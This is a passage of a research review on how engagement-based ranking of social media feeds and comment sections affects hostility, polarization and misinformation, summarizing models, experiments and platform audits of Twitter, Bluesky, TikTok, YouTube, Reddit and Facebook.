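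In the model, people want to learn the true answer to a question, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Their starting beliefs and the news items both follow bell curves centred on the truth. The people arrive one at a time, and each sees a ranked list of the news items.

1. Each person clicks on an item. They can see which side it is on but not how extreme it is. Most people prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.
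2. The person may then highlight the item, but only if it is within half a standard deviation of their own belief. People with more extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight anything at all.
3. The software adds 1 to the item's popularity for a click, or 1 + η if the person also highlighted it. It then updates the ranking for the next person.

The platform chooses η (eta), the extra weight of a highlight. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a person is willing to highlight is 1 − e^(−z²/2), where z is how many standard deviations their belief is from the middle. This probability is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

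Germano and colleagues show that the clicks on items at a position y are approximately proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is the supply of items at that position and μ(y) is their tendency to attract highlights. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of news and cluster around the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow the highlights, which peak on the left and on the right because people in the middle seldom highlight anything.

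In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 moved the items people clicked on further from the truth, from an average distance of 2.4 to 3.6, and widened the gap between what the two sides clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8. Letting each side's clicks and highlights count more towards its own ranking widened the gap further but barely changed the distance from the truth. Raising η also increased total engagement, so the platform gains from a setting that leaves its users worse informed. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight to make a high η less profitable.

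These results depend on people with extreme views being more active. When the researchers gave everyone the same chance of highlighting, raising η instead reduced the distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7 and the gap between the sides from 1.8 to 1.3. This happened because most people are near the middle and their highlights now dominated. The researchers cite a study of over 10 million Facebook users in which people with extreme views shared a disproportionate amount of the political news, but not of the sport or entertainment news. The same ranking formula could therefore do harm in politics and still be useful for restaurant reviews.

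The result about misinformation also depends on the assumption that the truth lies in the middle of the range of opinion, which makes every extreme item inaccurate by definition. On many questions, one side is closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides.

They also looked for the predicted effect in surveys from Italy and the United States, taken around the time of Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. After the change, people who relied on the internet for political information, especially on Facebook, became more likely to report extreme political positions and more affectively polarized, compared with people who didn't. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so anything else that affected the groups differently after January 2018 could have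 contributed.

Randomized experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in political attitudes over three months. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short, and that changing a few users' feeds may not show what happens when everyone's feed changes.

### Testing the model with people

Germano and Gómez also worked on two experiments that tested the model's assumptions and predictions, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 432 Americans read about immigration, vaccination, climate change and gender policies in May and June 2025. For each topic they saw ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it.

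About half of the people with extreme views would have done so (50% on the left and 47% on the right), compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. This supports the model's main assumption, but the difference is much smaller than in the formula, which gives someone exactly in the middle no chance of highlighting. An article's position mattered only a little, as moving it up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, other things being equal.

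The second experiment had 1,534 participants, whose choices changed the rankings that later participants saw. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 clicks. It also gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants separate rankings, each based only on that group's choices. In the second version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side than in the first, and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared list, 3.9 in the left's list and 5.5 in the right's.

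People clicked on more extreme articles for all four topics, though the difference for climate change was not statistically significant. The gap between the two sides' choices widened for every topic except gender policies. The researchers ran only three separate rankings for each topic and version, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as a single result, but the same pattern appeared when they grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

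Simulations based on the first experiment predicted these differences fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88. The simulations also leveled off after 200 to 300 interactions, whereas in the toy model hostile posts eventually take over. One likely reason is that ranking an article higher made people only slightly more likely to click on it, so they kept choosing some moderate articles wherever these appeared.

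The second version changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding likes and shares. In the simulations, personalization had the larger effect. A reward of 100 extra clicks is also deliberately extreme. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which use more signals, including comments. Their participants couldn't comment, so the experiment didn't test whether angry replies can drive the loop.

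## What ranking adds to the accounts people follow

Some of the hostility in a feed comes from the accounts a person follows. To measure how much ranking adds, researchers usually collect the person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, so a difference between the two can't come from whom the person follows.

In the earlier example, 8 of 100 posts in a person's ranked feed were hostile, compared with 5 of 100 in their chronological feed. If the rate across the platform is 2 in 100, the person's choice of accounts explains the rise from 2 to 5, and the audit attributes the rise from 5 to 8 to the ranked feed. Part of that increase may come from strangers' posts. If half of the ranked feed comes from followed accounts, with 6 hostile posts in 100, and half comes from strangers, with 10 in 100, the average is 8. In that case, ranking the followed accounts' posts raises the rate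 from 5 to 6, and adding strangers' posts raises it from 6 to 8.

Earlier ranking also affects the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that the ranked feed has already shown them. If the person in this example found a few of their angriest accounts that way, their chronological feed might otherwise have had 4 hostile posts in 100 instead of 5. The audit would still count the fifth as the person's own choice. Writers may also have learned to post what the ranking promotes, which would make both feeds more hostile without widening the gap between them. If ranking favours hostile posts, this kind of comparison will therefore tend to understate its total effect over the years.

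### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues collected the data for their audit, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, over two weeks in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, covering the page while it worked so that participants couldn't read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements.

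Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and said whether it expressed out-group animosity and whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side. The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD).

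| What participants rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 |
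| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The largest differences were in anger. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey (anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness) with the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms keep the ranking rules that bring people back.

The last two rows show that participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less. The overall advantage therefore probably came from tweets about other things. These results are the best answer to the objection that ranking may simply pick out what people like most from the accounts they follow.

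Readers can misjudge a stranger's tone, especially across party lines, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets. Its labels gave the same overall pattern, although it couldn't see the images or linked pages. Another 2023 audit of Twitter, by Bouchaud and colleagues, also found that the ranked feed favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

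Readers' views of the other side dropped as an immediate reaction to single tweets, and the effect may fade within the hour. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43%), although the larger political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The audit predates X's current ranking model.

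### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers used the survey answers to build a third feed for each person, based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed contained the ten tweets with the highest scores, with ties broken at random.

The stated-preference feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranked feed, both in the tweets and among their readers. It was also less partisan and had less out-group animosity, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

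This would make sense if people object to insults aimed at their own party but don't much mind those aimed at the other. Such a feed is more pleasant to read and more one-sided. Its tweets and Twitter's selection didn't leave readers with significantly different views of the two sides.

Many tweets tied because the rule allowed only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. This seemed to help, greatly reducing hostile content and avoiding the tilt towards the reader's own side. It still met participants' stated preferences equally well, because the tie-break only chose between tweets that the participant had rated equally.

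Each stated-preference feed came from a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. People might welcome polite posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained few. The tilt may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it.

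### Three feeds on Bluesky

Auditors of Twitter can compare its feeds, but they can't change the ranking rule. Bluesky, a smaller network that looks much like Twitter, lets outside developers build feeds that its users can choose. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this feature to test their own ranking rules in a randomized experiment, reported in *Nature* in 2026 as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

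A study recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election. Of these, 1,834 logged in to their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study.

The engagement-based feed took the posts that had drawn the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and the past week, and picked those most similar to posts the person had already engaged with. The chronological feed showed the newest posts first. The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", started from the engagement-based ranking and adjusted only the political posts. It lowered those that were likely to be toxic and those by people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and it raised those that a classifier rated as constructive.

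The engagement-based feed contained more moralized, emotional and toxic political content than the chronological one. The largest differences were in moral outrage and political content, which were roughly 37% higher before the election and nearly 80% higher after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. If 10 in 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, about 14 in 100 would do so in the engagement-based feed before the election and 18 after it.

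The researchers removed hate speech, spam and explicit material from all three feeds, so the experiment doesn't show how ranking affects the most abusive posts. Their engagement formula is also simpler than X's and has no separate weights for replies or reports, so the 37% figure may not apply to X.

#### Followed accounts and strangers

A chronological feed usually shows posts from the accounts a person follows, but Brady and colleagues describe the one in this experiment as sampled from Bluesky's general stream, and its mix of content closely matched the platform's as a whole. In the example at the start of this section, that is like comparing the ranked feed's 8 hostile posts with the platform's 2 instead of the chronological feed's 5. The experiment therefore shows how far an engagement-based feed departs from what everyone is posting, but it doesn't isolate what ranking adds to the accounts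 a person has chosen.

In every week of the study, posts from outside people's networks were more toxic than posts from accounts they followed. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside their networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. The researchers conclude that platform-wide popularity did more than personalization to spread toxic political posts. This may be right, but posts from outside people's networks were also more toxic in the chronological feed, where popularity played no part. At least some of the gap must exist because people avoid following the most toxic accounts.

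According to Brady and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm divided the feed about equally between posts from followed accounts and posts from strangers. The hostility that Milli and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from the strangers' posts, and not only from how the algorithm selected among posts from followed accounts.

#### What changed in the users

People with the engagement-based feed came to see partisans as more hostile towards each other, particularly after the election. But they weren't detectably more likely than people with the chronological feed to post, like or share hostile or political content.

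The second result does not rule out fairly large effects, because such engagement was rare and a few users accounted for much of it. In reply to a reviewer, Brady and colleagues calculated that their data could exclude falls of roughly 50–70% and rises of roughly 100–175% in how often people engaged with most types of content, so a 50% increase could have gone undetected. Eight weeks is also a short time for someone's way of writing to change.

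In surveys before the election, people with the engagement-based feed gave lower estimates of how much content on Bluesky was political (by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale) or toxic (by 3.75 points) than people with the chronological feed did. Yet their feeds contained more of both. Hashtags may partly explain this. Among political posts in the engagement-based feed, the most common hashtags came from Bluesky's art and book communities, whereas those in the chronological feed were more about politics and the news.

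#### The diversified feed

The diversified feed consistently showed less toxic content and less moral outrage than the engagement-based feed. Its users judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. After the election, they reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did.

A pilot in May 2024 shows how gentle such a rule can be. The researchers scored each post by the natural logarithm of its likes, multiplied by

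(0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

P(toxic) and P(constructive) are the classifier's estimated probabilities. A purely toxic post keeps 96.5% of its score, and a purely constructive post's score rises by 2%. A toxic post needs about 1,480 likes to tie with a constructive post that has 1,000. In the pilot's lists of the top 250 posts, 4.3% were toxic when ranked by likes alone and 2.8% under the new rule, close to the platform's rate of 2.9%. In lists this short, the difference is a few posts.

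In the full experiment, the diversified feed also showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement-based feed, although one of its rules was meant to promote such content. The researchers traced this partly to posts that made a reasoned argument and then added a line of moral condemnation. About 10% of the posts classed as constructive also counted as outrage, and the engagement-based feed favoured these. Limiting the most frequent posters also contributed, because on average they wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones.

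People in all three groups logged in about equally often, which Brady and colleagues take as a sign that platforms could show less of this content without losing activity. But the study required participants to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so their login rates are weak evidence of who would otherwise have stopped using the platform. The enjoyment ratings are better evidence, though they come from Bluesky's left-leaning users in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, when many may have been tired of political anger.

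### Mirror-image accounts on TikTok

TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom people follow, so comparing it with followed accounts would miss most of what its users see. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi instead compared automated accounts with opposite political interests. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which was also published in *Nature*.

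The researchers ran 323 accounts between 30 April and 11 November 2024, on real phones that they reset every week. Software made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Some accounts watched a minute each of up to 400 videos by Republican creators, and others did the same with videos by Democratic creators. All the accounts then watched ten seconds of each video that TikTok recommended. Three language models classified the transcripts of about 40,000 recommended videos by party and by whether they supported or attacked that party.

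On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. A preprint of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), gave 11.8% for the first figure. The imbalance consisted mainly of anti-Democratic videos recommended to Democratic accounts.

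The researchers measured the political direction of videos, so a calm criticism of Democratic immigration policy would count the same as an insulting one. Showing people attacks on their own side could plausibly annoy them, but this measure doesn't separate hostile videos from civil ones. If more anti-Democratic videos were circulating that autumn, even a feed that favored neither party could have produced some of the gap. The accounts were also all new, so people who have used TikTok for years may see something different.

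How researchers train automated accounts can determine what they find. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a pilot in which accounts passively watched a random selection of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, and TikTok's recommendations didn't become noticeably more political in either direction. The researchers then switched to videos from ten selected partisan channels, five on each side. Had they stopped after the pilot, they might have reported that TikTok doesn't personalize political content. A null result from automated accounts is hard to interpret unless the researchers first confirm that the platform has detected the interests the accounts were meant to show.

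### YouTube without a history

Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, removed the user's choices. Their software visited YouTube without logging in and opened a browser with no history for each starting video. They found these videos by searching for terms about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea. When the software tested Shorts, YouTube's short videos, it watched each one for 3, 15 or 60 seconds and then scrolled to the next recommendation.

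Recommendations for Shorts moved towards engaging but less varied content faster than those for long videos. An earlier audit of Shorts by Cakmak and Agarwal, which the paper cites, found a drift from serious topics towards entertainment. Someone who starts with a video about maritime law and ends up with dance clips loses some information but isn't led to anything hostile. These results don't support the old worry that YouTube steadily leads viewers towards political extremes, but they don't refute it either, because YouTube has almost nothing to personalize for a visitor with no history.

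The main evidence that YouTube's recommendations add little extreme material is older. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Ledwich and Zaitsev in which recommendations favoured mainstream media over radical or fringe channels. But a large 2020 audit found recommendation paths leading to extremist content. Studies of people's actual browsing found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos through subscriptions and outside links.

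Audits with automated accounts can find recommendations for extreme videos, but data on real users show that they rarely watch such videos unless they already lean that way. Researchers have called this conflict the "amplification paradox". The findings are compatible because automated accounts click on whatever they are programmed to, while people can ignore recommendations. An audit can therefore show that recommendations lead to extreme videos without showing that many people follow them.

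### Why the results differ

| Platform | Data from | Ranked feed compared with | Who or what judged the posts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | February 2023 | Newest posts from followed accounts | The readers, with GPT-4 as a check | Anger up 0.47 SD, out-group animosity up 0.24 SD |
| Bluesky | Autumn 2024 | Newest posts from the general stream | Classifiers and a language model | Moral outrage and political content up roughly 37%, later nearly 80% |
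| TikTok | April–November 2024 | Feeds of accounts trained on the other party's videos | Three language models reading transcripts | Republican accounts got 11.5% more matching content |
| YouTube | Published in 2025 | Shorts compared with long videos | Software, including measures of emotion and toxicity | Shorts moved faster towards less varied content |

The choice of comparison probably explains most of the disagreement. Only the Twitter audit directly measures what a ranked feed adds to the accounts people follow. If the Bluesky study had used a similar baseline, the increase in toxic posts might have looked larger, because followed accounts were less toxic than strangers. The increase in political content might have looked smaller, because committed partisans may follow unusually political accounts. The main comparisons in the TikTok and YouTube studies would not change if a platform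 doubled the hostile content in every feed, as long as it did so equally on both sides or in both formats.

The effect of ranking also depends on timing. On Bluesky, the same ranking rule produced about twice the relative increase after the election as before it. Political discussion grew across the platform, and daily posts, likes and follows all rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024. Newcomers' posts expressed slightly more moral outrage than those of established users but were no more toxic. The researchers couldn't randomize the date, so they can't say how much of the change came from the election and how much from the new users. A study that ended on election day would have found only the smaller effect. The Twitter data come from a February with no national election, and its ranked feed might have had worse effects in an October before one.

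The choice of classifier also affects the results. The Bluesky researchers used Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude enough to leave the discussion. One of their examples of a "toxic" post is a happy announcement, full of swearing, that somebody has fixed the interface of Blender, a 3D graphics program. The Twitter audit asked readers about hostility, and a reader would be unlikely to call that post hostile. The Bluesky team's first classifier for posts about social groups matched human coders' labels only 62% of the time, and they replaced it with a language model that reached 80%. With the new labels, the engagement-based feed appeared to amplify such posts more than it had with the original ones.

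## How comment sections are ranked and what they do to readers

A popular post attracts far more comments than anyone will get through, so the default order largely determines which ones people read. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) cites research in which people on some platforms viewed only 3% of the comments and most never changed the default order. When Böwing and Gildersleve applied different ranking rules to 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, the tone, relevance and readability of the top comments varied widely.

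### Four ways to sort comments

Many news sites put the newest comments first. Each comment therefore starts at the top, but newer ones push thoughtful comments down as quickly as pointless ones.

Another common method sorts comments by votes, usually upvotes minus downvotes. This can favor different comments than an editor would choose. In a study of the *New York Times* that Böwing and Gildersleve cite, readers preferred direct, confrontational comments, while editors picked more articulate and conciliatory ones.

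Subtracting votes also favours comments that many people have already seen. Reddit introduced a third method, which it calls "best", in October 2009 to deal with this. It ranks comments by their share of upvotes, but marks down those with few votes. The calculation treats the votes so far as a poll of everyone who might have voted, and works out how low the true share of upvotes could plausibly be. Statisticians call this figure the Wilson lower bound:

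score = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of votes that are upvotes, n is the number of votes and z sets how cautious the estimate is. The examples below use 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. For a comment with 9 upvotes out of 10 votes, the score is:

(0.9 + 0.192 − 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.0096)) / 1.384 = 0.60

For a comment with 80 upvotes out of 100, it is:

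(0.8 + 0.019 − 1.96 × √(0.0016 + 0.0001)) / 1.038 = 0.71

The second comment ranks higher although its share of upvotes is lower, because ten votes are weak evidence. The table adds two more comments.

| Upvotes out of all votes | Upvotes minus downvotes | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 8 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 80 of 100 | 60 | 80% | 0.71 |
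| 27 of 30 | 24 | 90% | 0.74 |

If the comment with 9 upvotes out of 10 votes keeps its 90% approval, it will rank above the one with 80 out of 100 by the time it has 30 votes. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes would still leave it far behind, with 24 points against 60. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes a similar example from xkcd creator Randall Munroe, who explained the method on Reddit's blog. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. With z set to 1.96, their scores are 0.62 and 0.54.

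The formula corrects only for small numbers of votes. If nearly everyone who votes on an insult in a partisan forum upvotes it, the insult gets a nearly perfect score.

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok use a fourth method, predicting which comments will be relevant or engaging. In 2019 a Facebook product manager listed the company's signals for public posts (Shen, *Making Public Comments More Meaningful*). They included signs of rule-breaking or engagement bait, what people said in surveys, whether people liked or replied to a comment, and whether the post's author had hidden or answered it. Facebook also began to favour comments from the author's friends. As in feeds, the drawback of counting replies is that a reply can be angry. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video app similar to TikTok, has started optimizing for the time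 people spend in the comments.

### Why early comments stay on top

Reddit's "best" order was meant to give late comments a fair chance. When the forum LessWrong adopted it, the announcement, *New best comment sorting system*, predicted that good late comments would become much more visible. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argued that the earliest comments still tended to stay on top. The documentation of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, describes the same problem and cites an analysis in which nearly all top comments were among the first posted.

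The formula uses only the votes a comment has received. Suppose the top comment in a thread has 80 upvotes out of 100 votes, which gives it a score of 0.71, and someone posts a better comment three hours later. With a single upvote, the new comment scores 0.21. To pass the top comment, it needs ten upvotes and no downvotes, from people who scroll down far enough to find it. By then most of the post's readers may have left.

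Some of the advantage of commenting early may be deserved, since the first person to make an obvious point usually gets the credit. But speed isn't a sign of quality, and Böwing and Gildersleve note that anger and anxiety strongly predict who comments at all. If angry people also comment sooner, which seems plausible but isn't tested in these sources, they would also get the best places. A site could reduce the problem by briefly showing a few new comments near the top, much as X's feed gives some obscure posts a trial.

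### How comments lift the post above them

A busy comment section can also help the post itself. Reddit's r/popular feed shows everyone trending posts from across the site in the same order, so researchers can study it without imitating individual users. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts, which stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average.

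The table shows how a post's odds of still being in the top 50 or top 10 two minutes later changed when one of its features doubled and the others stayed the same. Chan and colleagues call a comment "undesired" if a classifier rated it toxic or if it had been removed, presumably by a moderator or a bot.

| Feature that doubles | Odds of staying in top 50 | Odds of staying in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
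| Votes in the past 10 minutes | +161% | +75% |
| Total comments | +92% | +84% |
| Comments in the past 10 minutes | +19% | +28% |
| Share of comments that are undesired | +3% | +17% |
| Age of the post | −39% | −43% |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | −48% | −57% |

Recent activity also predicted a rise. A post with twice as many recent votes had 15% higher odds of moving up in the next two minutes, and one with twice as many recent comments had 7% higher odds. Posts with more comments in total mostly stayed where they were. Posts with a larger share of undesired comments weren't significantly more likely to rise, but they had slightly lower odds of falling.

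These figures are correlations from r/popular, so they can't show which features Reddit's software used. The last row is a reason for caution, because it makes little sense for a popularity ranking to penalize upvotes. Chan and colleagues suspect that the score is a proxy for something they couldn't observe. The same could be true of the undesired comments. For example, news of a scandal might stay in the top 10 because it is important, and attract insults for the same reason.

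#### What a higher position brings

Posts higher on r/popular received more comments. The rate of commenting fell fairly steadily from second place to eightieth and then dropped sharply. Higher posts also attracted a slightly larger proportion of undesired comments. The ratio of undesired to other comments fell by about 0.064% per place, or about 6% over the whole list.

The comments already under a post predicted later comments much better. When the share of undesired comments doubled, new undesired comments arrived about 84% faster and other comments about 14% more slowly. People may be copying the tone they find, or polite people may be staying away. Some subjects may also attract bad comments throughout, whatever the earlier comments are like.

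A post's position seems to cause some of the extra activity. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics community, using a public copy of Reddit's code to recalculate each post's score. When two posts have almost the same score, which one ranks higher is close to chance, so a jump in comments when one overtakes the other must come mostly from position. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments. The gain from moving up one place was smaller further down the ranking.

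Together, the two studies suggest that comments help keep a post near the top, and that being near the top brings it more comments. This can happen without hostility, so a thread about a last-minute goal can benefit as much as a political quarrel. The small figures for undesired comments suggest that Reddit's ranking mostly rewarded activity of any kind.

### The same comments in a different order

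Everyone who sorts a Reddit thread by "best" sees the comments in roughly the same order. TikTok can personalize its comments and doesn't let users change their order. The TikTok audit tested for personalization in April 2025 with 22 automated accounts. Nine had been trained to appear left-leaning, eight had been trained to appear right-leaning, and five had no history. All 22 opened the same 65 videos about the 2024 US election, from politically neutral channels whose comments included many from both sides.

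The accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments on each video. The researchers compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two lists that share nine of their ten comments have a distance of 0.18. The average distance was below 0.08 for every video, so more than half of all pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten comments.

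On about a quarter of the videos, the order of comments clearly varied more between groups of accounts than within them. The order tended to differ more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts when one side dominated the discussion. TikTok's website shows only five or six comments at a time, so two people shown the same ten comments in a different order could get different first impressions.

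It is much less certain that TikTok moves comments up when readers are likely to agree with them. Only five videos combined strong reordering with a reasonable mix of opinions, and all five came from the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, but left-leaning accounts did not consistently see left-leaning comments higher up. The researchers made 100 comparisons (ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment), and about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They describe this part of their work as exploratory.

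The accounts only searched and watched, so TikTok had no likes or replies to learn from. The videos were also five or six months old, and TikTok may reorder comments more actively while an argument is still going on.

### What opposing comments do to a post

Dante Donati and Lena Song tested how comments affect readers by showing people the same post with different comments, in a Facebook experiment with about a million people. They describe it in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, September 2026). An earlier draft, *Social Media Comments* (Donati and Song, April 2026), has more detail on some of the results.

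The researchers worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organization. In early 2025 they paid Facebook to show posts on five subjects, including policing and voting rights, to about 135,000 people, and collected the comments. Between 26 March and 13 April they advertised posts on one of these subjects, environmental justice, to new people. Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned each person to see posts with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. All the comments came from the first campaign. Software immediately hid any new comment from everyone except its writer, so later viewers saw only the chosen ones.

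The table uses the April figures. The second column gives the share of people who took each action when there were no comments, and the others give the relative change.

| Action | No comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engagement | 0.485% | +10% | +13% | +18% |
| Expanding the post | 0.254% | +19% | +19% | +19% |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 0.020% | No clear change | No clear change | +45% |
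| Clicking the link | 0.228% | No clear change | No clear change | +15% |

Engagement rose by 13% across the three versions with comments. Facebook doesn't show the comments on an advertisement until somebody clicks, so people decided whether to look without knowing what the comments said. The second row is therefore the same for all three versions. Opposing comments made a difference only among the few people in every thousand who had opened the post.

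The 45% increase (43% in the September version) is large only in relative terms. The rates imply about 53 reactions, comments and shares from the 264,000 people who saw no comments, and about 77 from the 265,000 who saw opposing comments. The difference is statistically significant, but because it amounts to only about two dozen actions, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The increase in link clicks is more certain because it involves more people.

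Rudeness doesn't seem to explain the result, so disagreement alone may be enough to draw people in. The supportive and opposing comments had similar average toxicity scores, and the result held when Donati and Song left out posts with very toxic comments.

Most of the extra reactions, comments and shares supported the post. Donati and Song suggest that people who agreed with the post may have wanted to defend it, while critics may have felt that someone had already made their point. The organization's average cost per link click also fell from $4.69 to $4.00 with opposing comments.

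#### Differences by sex and area

Opposing comments raised men's engagement by 26% and women's by 9%, though the increase for women wasn't statistically significant. Men also responded to supportive comments, so for them the presence of a discussion mattered as well as which side the comments took.

In strongly Republican areas, opposing comments roughly doubled the rate of reactions, comments and shares. In strongly Democratic areas, the effects were small and uncertain. Conservatives may have engaged because they found comments they agreed with under a post they disagreed with. But the data are for areas, not individuals, so the extra activity could also have come from progressives living there. Most of it was supportive, which would fit that explanation.

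All the posts were progressive, so every opposing comment was conservative. Separating the effect of opposition from the effect of conservatism would require repeating the experiment with progressive comments under a conservative post. The results may also not apply to posts where readers have less at stake, such as a shampoo advertisement or a friend's holiday photo.

#### Donations and attitudes

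Facebook's data can't show what people thought of the organization afterwards. Donati and Song therefore recruited about 5,000 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 3,868 who passed an attention check and finished. Each person saw three posts with either no comments, supportive comments or opposing comments.

People spent 64 seconds on the three posts without comments, and 25 to 28 seconds longer when the posts had either supportive or opposing comments. Opposing comments also shifted attitudes away from the organization's position by about 0.13 standard deviations, while supportive comments had little effect on attitudes.

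Participants had a chance to win $100 and could promise in advance to give part of it to Color of Change. Of those who saw no comments, 73% promised something. Opposing comments lowered this share by 5.5 percentage points, or 7.5% in relative terms (7.2% in the September version). Democrats and Republicans both became less willing to give, with no significant difference between them. But opposing comments made Democrats much angrier than supportive ones did, whereas Republicans were less angry.

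An organization could still raise more money by leaving such comments up. If 15% more people click through to its website and each is 7.5% less likely to give, the number of donors rises by about 6%, because 1.15 × 0.925 = 1.06. This assumes that the extra visitors are as generous as the usual ones. Donati and Song doubt that, since many of the extra visitors came from conservative areas. Facebook benefits from the additional activity whether or not anybody donates.

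The attitude and donation results come from a single survey session in which people were instructed to look at the posts. On Facebook, most people never opened the comments, so the average effect on everyone who scrolls past a post must be far smaller than 7.5%, unless the effects of seeing such comments repeatedly add up.

### Who writes the comments

Most people read comments, but few write them. In Donati and Song's survey, 86% of people said they read comments on social media at least sometimes, and more than half said they did so often. A small minority of very active users produce most online political content. In *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), Lisa Oswald and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across platforms and cultures.

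Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, measured how unevenly people comment on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. They collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on its most-read articles between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. The top 1% each wrote roughly 24 to 31 times as much as the average commenter, depending on the subject. These figures exclude people who read without commenting, so the most active commenters were an even smaller share of the whole audience. The imbalance was greatest in political news and under the most popular stories, and it grew before presidential elections.

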